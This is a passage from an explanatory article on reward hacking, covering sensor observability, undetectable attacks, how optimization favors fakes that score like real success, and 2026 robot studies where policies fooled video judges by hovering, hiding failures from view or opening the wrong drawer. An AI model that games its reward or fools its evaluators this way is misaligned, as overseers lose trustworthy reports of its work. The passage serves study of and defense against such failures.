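| 21 | −33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |

In the ten steps from step 1 to step 11, h grows about 58-fold, and the reading stays at zero from step 2 on.

The pulse leaves a trace, the reading of −0.02 at step 1. A designer with perfect readings who knew that h(0) was exactly zero could use it to work out everything that followed. The equation y(1) = h(0) + u(0) gives u(0), which gives h(1), and so on. This amounts to the rule h(t+1) = 1.5h(t) − 0.5y(t+1), which also multiplies any error in the assumed h(0) by 1.5 at each step. An error of 0.01 at the start becomes 0.58 after ten steps and 33 after twenty, as large as the corrosion the designer is looking for. If the pipe already has h(0) = 0.01, the policy needs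 no pulse, and the record is zero throughout, just as for a sound pipe. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) makes the general point that an input of this kind changes the readings exactly as a different starting state would, so a monitor with no information about the starting state cannot detect it, but one with some information may.

A policy can arrive at this input without aiming to hide corrosion. Suppose the pipe starts with p(0) = 0 and h(0) = 0.01, and the reward at each step is −|y|, which penalizes seepage. Patching with u = −h keeps every reading at zero and earns a total of 0, the highest possible. A repair with u(0) = 0.02 removes all the corrosion in one step but produces a reading of 0.03, so it earns −0.03 in total. Any other way of dealing with the corrosion also makes at least one reading nonzero, so an optimizer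 that maximizes this reward patches at every step and lets the corrosion grow.

The input has to grow along with h, so a real policy would eventually run out of patch. The seepage would then appear in the readings, provided the episode lasted long enough. A small penalty on the size of u would also change the calculation, but a designer can apply one only if something records u.

### What recording the actions adds

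If the record includes u, the corrosion is easy to find because h(t) = y(t+1) − u(t). Each value of h comes from one reading and one input, so errors no longer build up from step to step. For the untouched sound pipe, both columns of the record contain zeros, while for the patched pipe the inputs are −0.01, −0.015, −0.0225 and so on.

The reward has to use this record. Even with a complete log of inputs, a reward of −|y| is still highest for patching. A reward of −|y(t+1)| − |y(t+1) − u(t)| penalizes both seepage and corrosion. With h(0) = 0.01, the one-step repair now incurs a penalty of 0.03 for the seepage and 0.01 for the initial corrosion, 0.04 in all. The penalty for patching is 0.01 at the first step, 0.015 at the second and 0.0225 at the third, for a total of 0.0475, which already exceeds the penalty for the repair.

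In a linear system, recording every input restores the conditions that Kalman's test assumes. But the log has to contain the inputs that actually reached the system. If a gripper slips, the command to close it is not an accurate record of the force on the object, and a log of the robot's actions leaves out wind, passers-by and other machines. In a nonlinear system, even a complete log may not be enough. The robot that never pushes the box has an accurate record of doing nothing, and that record is the same whether the box is full or empty.

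### When the readings are enough without the actions

In some systems, the sensor readings determine the state even when nobody records the inputs. Such a system is *strongly observable*, meaning that for every starting state and every sequence of inputs, a finite number of readings determines the starting state. Equivalently, the readings can stay at zero forever only if the system starts at zero. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends this property to systems in which an adversary controls some of the sensors and actuators.

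There is a rank test for this as well. Stack the first n readings into one vector Y and the first n inputs into another vector U. Then

Y = Mx(0) + NU,

where M is Kalman's matrix and N collects the effects of the inputs on the readings. Kalman's test asks whether Mx(0) can be zero for a nonzero x(0). Strong observability also requires that no inputs can cancel it, which means that the combined matrix [M N] must have rank n + rank N. In the pipe example, y(0) = p(0) and y(1) = h(0) + u(0). A change in h(0) and an opposite change in u(0) leave both readings the same, so the test fails.

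This condition rules out every invariant zero. It also rules out every pair of behaviors that give the same readings forever but pass through different states, because the argument for recovering x(0) from the readings also applies from any later time. If no input is redundant, the readings determine the actions too.

The cart with a position sensor and an unrecorded motor is strongly observable. Its equations are p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t), so two successive positions give the velocity, and two successive velocities give the push. The cart differs from the pipe in how long the input takes to affect the sensor reading. With one input, one sensor and an n-dimensional state, the number of invariant zeros is n minus the number of steps before the input affects the reading (counting repeated zeros separately). A push on the cart changes the velocity after one step and the position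 after two, so the cart has 2 − 2 = 0 invariant zeros. A patch on the pipe changes the seepage after one step, so the pipe has 2 − 1 = 1. A linear system is never strongly observable when it has more unrecorded inputs than sensor values and none of the inputs is redundant. This alone rules out strong observability for an arm with seven independent motors and a single distance sensor.

The guarantee doesn't cover the final state of an episode, because a push changes the cart's velocity one step before it affects the position reading. The last reading shows that the cart is at the dock, but not how the final push changed its velocity. A cart that has stopped and one that is about to run into the wall can therefore have the same record. Taking one more reading, a step after the episode ends, separates them.

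### Undetectable attacks

Engineers who protect power grids and water networks study the same equations. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) treat an attack as an unknown input to a linear system. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces could also have come from some starting state with no attack. They prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the system's zero dynamics, the motions that leave every reading at zero. Such attacks exist exactly when the system has invariant zeros. If the unknown input is the optimizer's action instead of an attack, the same theorem describes which actions can leave a reward computed from the readings unchanged.

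Their examples include an attack that destabilizes a model power system with three generators and one that steals water from a reservoir in a model network. The attacker knows the system's equations and its full state at all times. That is a worst-case assumption for a power grid, but a policy trained in simulation may well receive the full state, as in Lang and colleagues' model.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also compare static and dynamic monitors. A static monitor checks each set of readings separately, without using the system's equations to relate them over time. It can never detect an attack that acts only on the physical system and not on the sensors. A dynamic monitor, which uses the equations and the whole record, can detect many of these attacks. Adding test signals that the attacker does not know about exposes some attacks, such as replaying old sensor recordings, but does not help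 in the worst case. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to everything else, so an input that had no net effect on the readings before still has none. For the same reason, noise cannot expose an attack that was undetectable without it. Noise can also make other attacks undetectable if their effects look like ordinary noise.

A reward that scores each reading separately and adds up the scores has the same weakness as a static monitor. A reward for keeping the cart still, for example, needs at least two successive positions.

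### When nobody knows the equations

All these tests require the designer to know A, B, C and D, or their nonlinear counterparts. The designer often has to infer them from data, and different systems can produce the same data. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reveal. The rest could be stable or growing, and input-output experiments would give the same results.

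In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for systems with a finite number of hidden states and random transitions. They construct two three-state models that have different transition probabilities between hidden states but give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. A learner with a complete record of its actions and observations therefore cannot determine which model is correct, however much data it collects.

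They also tested how this affects planning. In a simulated hallway, planners had to bring the system to a middle state where the sensors gave ambiguous observations. One planner was rewarded for the observations typical of that state, and another for the state itself, using a learned model. Being in the middle produced the same mixture of observations as being completely uncertain about the system's position. The first planner could therefore get as much reward by resetting the system, which made its position uncertain, as by staying in the middle, and it performed unnecessary resets. The second planner behaved correctly once it had enough data to estimate the transitions. In another hallway, where the observations clearly identified the middle state, rewarding observations worked well from the start, while rewarding states did worse until the learned model became accurate.

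## What does an optimizer do with behaviors that score the same?

When a real grasp and a hover produce the same readings, a designer who trains on the reward can lose at most the difference in true value between the best and worst behaviors that produce those readings. Which of these behaviors the training produces depends on how much effort each one takes, how easily the training finds it, and what the policy did at the start.

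### Two bounds from the spread

Let M be the highest true value in a class and m the lowest, so the spread is M − m. A reward computed from the readings gives every member the same score r. The errors |M − r| and |r − m| add up to at least M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Setting r to the midpoint (M + m)/2 makes the largest error exactly (M − m)/2, the smallest possible. In the earlier table of hand positions, A (a real grasp, worth 1) and C (a hover, worth 0) share a reading even with both sensors, so any score is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

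Now suppose that a reward R stays within ε of the true value u for every behavior. Let τ̂ be the behavior with the highest reward and τ* the one with the highest true value. Then

u(τ̂) ≥ R(τ̂) − ε ≥ R(τ*) − ε ≥ u(τ*) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because τ̂ maximizes R. Choosing by reward therefore loses at most 2ε. The same argument applies to policies, because averaging errors of at most ε gives an error of at most ε. If training ends with a reward η below the maximum, the loss is at most 2ε + η.

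If a designer scores every class at its midpoint, ε is half the largest spread, so the loss is at most the largest spread. The loss can reach this limit in the hand example, where midpoint scoring gives A and C 0.5 each and every other position 0, so a maximizer may settle on C and lose the full 1. Errors also add up over time, so an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1 over an episode of 100 steps.

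### Scoring each class by its worst member

A cautious designer can score each class of indistinguishable behaviors by the true value of its worst member. The reward then never overstates the true value, so whatever behavior the training finds is worth at least its score. If training maximizes this reward, that score is at least as high as the score of the class containing the best behavior. The loss is therefore at most the difference in true value between the best and worst members of that class, however widely true values vary within other classes.

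Suppose one class contains a single behavior worth 0.6, and another contains behaviors worth anything from 0 to 1.4. Scoring each class by its midpoint favors the second class, 0.7 to 0.6, and training may then produce a behavior worth 0. Scoring each class by its worst member selects the behavior worth 0.6 and rules out any chance of 1.4.

With the hand, worst-member scoring gives {A, C} a reward of 0, the same as everything else, so training has nothing to learn from. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result in a model of a robot that improves some things a person cares about and may damage others. If nothing limits the damage, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. Worst-member scoring is useful only if the designer can rule out the bad members or add a sensor that separates them from the good ones.

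### The starting policy and the exponential tilt

When behaviors score the same, the reward does not favor any of them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that training moves toward the ones that are easier to produce, such as a fabricated argument that scores as well as a valid proof. The starting policy also affects the outcome, because training can reinforce only behaviors that the policy tries.

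Many training methods, including the usual ones for language models, subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The training maximizes

F(π) = Σ π(τ)R(τ) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where a smaller β means stronger optimization. To find the maximum, define

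π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this into F gives

F(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. The policy π* is an *exponential tilt* of the starting policy. If two behaviors have equal reward, the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as in the starting policy.

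Suppose a robot starts with 1 percent real grasps, 10 percent fakes and 89 percent failures. Real grasps and fakes earn 1, failures earn 0, and exp(1/β) = 100. The weights become 1 × 100, 10 × 100 and 89 × 1, which add up to 1,189. Dividing by that total gives the middle column of this table:

| Outcome | Start | Equal reward | Fake cheaper by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 1% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
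| Fake | 10% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Failure | 89% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| Fakes per real grasp | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The rate of real success rises more than eightfold, so a designer who tracks it sees progress while fakes become the majority. The rate can never exceed 1/11, or about 9 percent, however strong the optimization.

The last column subtracts a penalty for motor energy, which is 0.2 reward units larger for a real grasp than for a fake. The energy meter distinguishes the two behaviors, but the penalty favors the fake. At exp(1/β) = 100, it multiplies the ratio of fakes to real grasps by exp(0.2/β) = 100^0.2, or about 2.5. As optimization gets stronger, real success rises from 1 percent to a peak of about 3.8 percent near exp(1/β) = 36, then falls below 1 percent by exp(1/β) = 100,000. At that point training has caused reward hacking, a rise in reward together with a fall in true value.

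### When the tilt is exact

The formula assumes that training can choose any distribution over behaviors. This is true for a single response to a given prompt, and in a deterministic world with a known starting state, where the actions determine the whole behavior. The assumption fails when chance affects the outcome, because training can change which actions a policy takes but not how likely each outcome is after a given action.

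Suppose a robot starts by attempting a real grasp half the time and faking one the other half. Attempts succeed half the time and otherwise visibly fail, while fakes always work, so there are initially two fakes for every real grasp. A real grasp and a fake both earn a reward of 1, but an attempt earns only 0.5 on average because it can fail. With exp(1/β) = 100, the optimum multiplies the probability of faking by 100 and that of attempting by only 100^0.5 = 10, before rescaling. The robot then fakes ten times for every attempt and twenty times for every real grasp.

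*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the tilt to predict which kinds of outcome will become more frequent. When the penalty is strong, an outcome does so if and only if its average reward under the starting policy exceeds the average over all behaviors. If most early behaviors are low-scoring failures, fakes can therefore become more frequent even when real successes score higher. In the paper's robot experiments, the formula was exact for a policy that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, but only a first-order description when training adjusted the whole network, because this also creates new behavior.

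### Shared parameters shift the mix

A neural network's parameters affect many behaviors, so reinforcing one behavior also changes the probabilities of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models that earn a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts a response and 0 otherwise. They assume that the check accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

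Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The expected reward is p = p_G + p_H, so it does not depend on how acceptance divides between correct responses and hacks. Let q = p_H/p be the hacked share. The analysis uses gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest, so p never falls. Since p_G = p(1 − q), correctness changes at the rate

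dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt.

Rising acceptance increases correctness, while a rising hacked share reduces it. Moya and colleagues prove that the flow produces reward hacking if and only if, at some moment, the rising hacked share lowers correctness faster than rising acceptance raises it.

They also derive when the hacked share grows. Let v_G, v_H and v_N be the gradients of the logarithms of the three probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest in proportion. With all three probabilities positive, q grows exactly when

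(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The term with q is the *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows when hacks make up more of the accepted responses, because they contribute more to the reward gradient. The other term is *leakage* from correctness to hacks. Leakage is positive when parameter changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, learning to bring the hand near the ball could make leakage positive if it helped hovering more than grasping. Leakage can also be negative and outweigh the hack bias.

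In the simplest case, each of the three outcomes has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows whenever q > 1/2. The more common accepted outcome grows relative to the rarer one, although both earn the same reward, because the gradient changes each accepted outcome's number in proportion to that outcome's probability. With ten fakes per real grasp, the number for fakes at first rises ten times as fast as the number for real grasps.

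Starting from the same 1, 10 and 89 percent, this flow raises real grasps to only about 1.8 percent, when fakes reach 51 percent. Real grasps then decline, falling back to 1 percent when fakes reach about 92 percent and approaching zero as training continues. With the same rewards and starting rates, the tilt raised real grasps to 8.4 percent.

Moya and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting mix in a small simulated task. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout. Their growth condition applies only at the current moment, since the gradients change as the parameters move. The proofs also do not cover the finite, noisy steps of practical training.

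### Effort moves to what the score measures

When a score leaves out an aspect of the work, behaviors that differ only in that aspect score the same, and training can raise the score by taking time or energy away from it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this as a problem of pay in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, workers have several tasks, some harder to measure than others, and paying for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. The model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

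Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a robot acting for a person who cares about L attributes of the world. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes, and the robot's score depends on only J < L of them. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and increase its score.

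Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

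The loss can be much larger when attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever attributes the designer scores, the final true value can be arbitrarily low if an unscored attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because gains in the scored attributes eventually stop making up for losses in the unscored ones. The 2ε bound still applies, but ε is unlimited if an attribute can fall without limit.

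### Is the distortion inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover. They derive this from axioms they consider undeniable: quality has N ≥ 2 dimensions, evaluation reduces them to K < N numbers, the agent responds to evaluation, and its resources are finite.

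Their proof also needs an assumption about how the agent divides its effort. Dimension i has true weight w_i. If the evaluation covers it with weight r_i, the agent acts as though its weight were λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i. If the evaluation does not cover it, the agent acts as though its weight were (1 − λ)w_i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the designer's own goals. For example, suppose two dimensions have true weights of 1, the evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1, and λ = 0.5. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered dimension and 20 percent into the other. True value is then about 5 percent lower than under an even split, which would be best.

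The axioms alone do not imply any such loss. They don't restrict how the evaluation computes its numbers, so it could return a single number equal to the true value. Then K = 1 is less than N, but an agent that maximizes this number does exactly what the designer wants. Many combinations of qualities share a score, but they also share a true value, so every class has zero spread. Wang and Huang object that an agent with a single score can optimize along only one direction in the space of qualities, which leaves the others uncontrolled. But if that direction raises true value fastest, the agent needs no other. Designers rarely have such a score, but the problem is error in the score rather than how many values it returns.

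A further axiom is that the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an agent can use, since tools interact in pairs. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the covered share K/N falls toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given share of dimensions uncovered. This step assumes that distortion always grows as coverage shrinks. They attribute that assumption to their main proposition, which does not prove it.

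Their own model contains counterexamples. If the example above keeps one measured dimension but the total rises from 2 to 100, all with equal weight, coverage falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the loss of true value also falls, from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent. With nothing measured, the agent's weights are proportional to the true ones and the loss is zero. For an agent driven almost entirely by its evaluation (λ = 0.99), the loss instead rises from 29 percent at 2 dimensions to 80 percent at 100, but is below 1 percent at a million. The model supports the narrower conclusion that an agent moves effort away from a dimension when the score gives that dimension no weight and rewards others separately.

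### When more reward can mean less value

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a change of policy could raise the reward but lower the true value. They call the reward and the true value *hackable* if some policy π′ has a higher expected reward than another policy π but a lower expected true value. Otherwise, they call them *unhackable*.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan for which rooms to clean. Plans that differ only in the kitchen get the same reward, so plans with equal reward can differ by 1 in true value. But each extra point of reward raises the lowest possible true value by at least 1, so a plan with a higher reward never has a lower true value. A reward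 for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together.

The safe case is no longer safe when policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. The reward for the attic and the bedroom gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.1, so it ranks the second policy higher, even though the first has a true value of 1 and the second only 0.1.

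Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the available policies include some policy and every small change to its action probabilities, an unhackable reward must rank all the available policies exactly as the true value does, unless the reward or the true value scores them all the same. This is because expected reward and expected true value are both linear functions of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions rise in the same direction or one is constant, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when considering only policies that earn nearly the highest reward, or only those that act almost deterministically, because those sets still contain such steps.

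This means that a non-constant reward computed from sensor readings is hackable if it gives the same expected score to two policies with different expected true values. The theorem covers finite worlds in which rewards depend on the current state and action.

Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable rewards. The original theorem stated that any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts (the discounted number of times they take each action in each state) has an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, if a set has only two policies and they differ in true value, any reward that distinguishes them either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which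 makes it hackable. When the visit counts do not all lie on one line, a reward can give some policies the same score while still distinguishing others. The paper also gives another proof of the result about small changes, which covers errors in a model of how the world responds to actions as well as errors in the reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one, and a pair of policies can count even if training would never reach either. By the 2ε argument, if expected reward stays within ε of expected true value, a policy that earns more reward can be worse by at most 2ε.

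## What has happened when policies were trained on such rewards?

In 2026, several groups tested whether training finds policies that earn more reward but deliver less true value. They trained policies on scores from video, test suites or other automatic checks, and separately measured whether each policy did what its designers wanted.

### Robots that learn from a video judge alone

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or picking up a can, in four simulators and on a real table. Each robot started with random movements. Its only reward came from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, which estimated from video how far the robot had progressed toward a written goal. The paper compared its own reward model, also called SOLE-R1, with several specialized robot reward models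 and with general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

To find out why the other tasks failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, the highest progress the judge reported, with true success, the highest value of a ground-truth reward. With GPT-5 or a Gemini model as the judge, most failed tasks had high perceived success but true success near zero. With SOLE-R1, both were usually low. Those robots had received too little guidance to learn the task, but they had not fooled the judge.

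The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| View left the object's state unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
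| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The sample is small, so gaps of a few points mean little, but false reports of success are clearly the most common problem for the three judges on the right. These judges mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Each robot had one of its two cameras on its wrist, so moving the arm also changed the view. The robots learned to move objects or the camera into positions where the judges confidently reported success.

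Both the sensor and the score contributed to these failures. A contact that happens between two frames leaves little trace in the video, and a gripper can hide whether it holds anything, so even a perfect judge could not always settle those cases from the images. But Schroeder and colleagues found that the general models often reported success when the images contradicted it, which is a fault in the score. SOLE-R1's training videos included failures, which the researchers had made by inserting random movements into expert demonstrations. When they retrained the judge without these failures and kept the cameras the same, robots more often earned reward by hovering near a target, lining up with it or hiding a failure from view, which also suggests a fault in the score.

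The full version of SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when the view was ambiguous. This made it harder to exploit, but it also withheld reward from the near misses that a robot must build on to learn a task. Scoring each class of indistinguishable behaviors by its worst member has the same drawback.

### A more accurate judge

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tried to make video judges more accurate. Most public robot recordings show successes, so a judge trained on them sees few failures. The researchers created failures by changing a video's instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting successful videos short.

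RoboReward 8B is a judge model trained on about 45,000 episodes to predict a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). On 2,831 test episodes with human-checked grades, its average error was 0.67, the lowest of 22 models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a robotics model from Google DeepMind, had an average error of 0.91.

Lee and colleagues then used both judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks and compared the results with those from training on a person's verdicts. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

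| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate judge produced the better policy, and in simulation the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. They conclude that a judge's accuracy on recorded episodes is a useful guide to how well it will work in training. But the success rates don't show what the robots did when they failed, or whether the judge rewarded those failures.

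In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding by the developers of Robometer, another video judge, that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object, and that training then reinforced the mistake. In their own test, Luo and colleagues gave RoboReward 8B the instruction to open the top drawer. It gave videos of the robot opening the top drawer an average grade of 4.83, and videos of it opening the middle drawer 4.91. Changing the instructions in the training data had not taught the judge to check which drawer the instruction named.

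### The right action on the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if it did not succeed and the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm further out. The simulator measured both drawers, but the judge never received the measurements.

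The main judge, Robometer, received the instruction and eight frames from a fixed camera, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. As a control, other runs from the same starting policy used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run took 5,040 episodes, and the researchers tested every trained policy on the same 512 simulated episodes.

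Training on the Robometer reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the control reward raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Across eight runs of each kind, the gap in wrong-drawer failures was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The runs differed only in their reward, so the reward caused the gap. RoboReward 8B had the same effect as Robometer.

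Luo and colleagues also ran most of these policies, without further training, on a real robot arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. The table shows the final rates. Its last row is for a repaired version of Robometer's reward.

| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
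| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With 120 real trials per row, the difference in success between the trained policies is within the margin of error, but the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the policies trained on Robometer and on the simulator's measure is larger than that margin. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that both rewards worked.

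The exponential tilt explains why both outcomes became more common. Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Most episodes achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both kinds of high-scoring episode. The researchers also trained a second starting policy and matched its episodes from before and after training. In five runs, 302 low-scoring failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

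Stronger optimization can also reduce success, as it did in the earlier example where the fake took less effort than the real behavior. In one drawer run with the policy that could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54.

### An accuracy figure that hid the problem

A common measure of a judge's accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer scored 0.850 on this measure. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 0.539, barely better than chance.

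The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 did neither. Robometer's figure for the 352 was 0.914, so the overall figure is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76, because common, easily recognized failures dominated the average. Training favored the rarer failures that the judge could not distinguish from success.

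The correlation Lee and colleagues found between a judge's accuracy and policy success can still hold, because a judge that recognizes most failures helps a policy succeed more often, as Robometer did. But overall accuracy is little help in predicting which failures will become more common during training.

### The camera showed which drawer opened

The score caused the drawer failures. Luo and colleagues kept the same images and changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the middle drawer had opened, 0.75 against 0.60 on average. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, almost every score fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. Robometer's scores therefore depended on the kind of task in the instruction but not on which drawer it named.

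To compute the repaired reward, the researchers copied the simulator's state after each simulated episode, moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. When Robometer scored the new frames, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The old and new frames differed only in the positions of the other drawers, which confirms that the original images showed whether the upper drawer had moved.

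Training on the repaired reward gave about the same results as training on the simulator's own measure. Rendering the final state again without moving anything did not help, so the reset removed the problem. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other drawer had moved more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all the starting policy's successes had nudged another drawer, so the rule also withheld reward from good episodes.

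The repair works by removing information. In the new frames, opening the upper drawer looks much like opening nothing, which does no harm because both are failures. But the new frames also hide whether a successful robot also opened the upper drawer, so this reward cannot discourage opening both. The method also needs the full state of the scene, which is available in a simulator but not from a real robot's camera. The real-robot trials tested policies that had already been trained in simulation.

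### Predicting which mistake will spread

In a second task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer's scores also depended on position, and were higher for stacks that used the cube from the second of two positions, whether that was the red cube or the decoy.

Luo and colleagues used these scores to predict the result for three arrangements before training:

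| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-cube stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, nearly red decoy second | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Nearly red decoy first, red cube second | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Red cube first, nearly red or blue decoy second | No rise | 18% | 0% |

In the first arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so training favored the decoy. Swapping the cubes put the correct one in the position that Robometer scored higher, and the same bias then trained the robot to stack correctly in 88 percent of trials. In the third arrangement, the robot trained with decoys of both colors. Robometer separated blue from red more clearly, which was enough to make the red cube's position score higher overall. A reward for correct stacks eliminated wrong stacks in all three arrangements, as did the repaired reward when tested in the first.

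These predictions used a check that a designer can run before training. Someone labels each episode in one set from the starting policy as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the judge scores it. The check predicts that wrong-object failures will become more common if their average score is higher than that of the episodes they compete with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other episode, so the check compared those failures with the average of all episodes. In the stacking task, choosing one cube meant not choosing the other, so it compared wrong-cube failures with correct stacks.

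The check was right in all nine studies, seven of which had a prediction on record before training. It took 120 to 512 episodes, about a tenth or less of a single training run. But it can only test for mistakes that someone has thought to label, and the starting policy must sometimes make the mistake, or there is nothing to score.

### Test suites as partial readings of programs

Language models that write code often train on a reward from a *verifier*, a program that checks each answer automatically. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests. It runs a submitted program p on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, so the reading is

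O(p) = (p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)).

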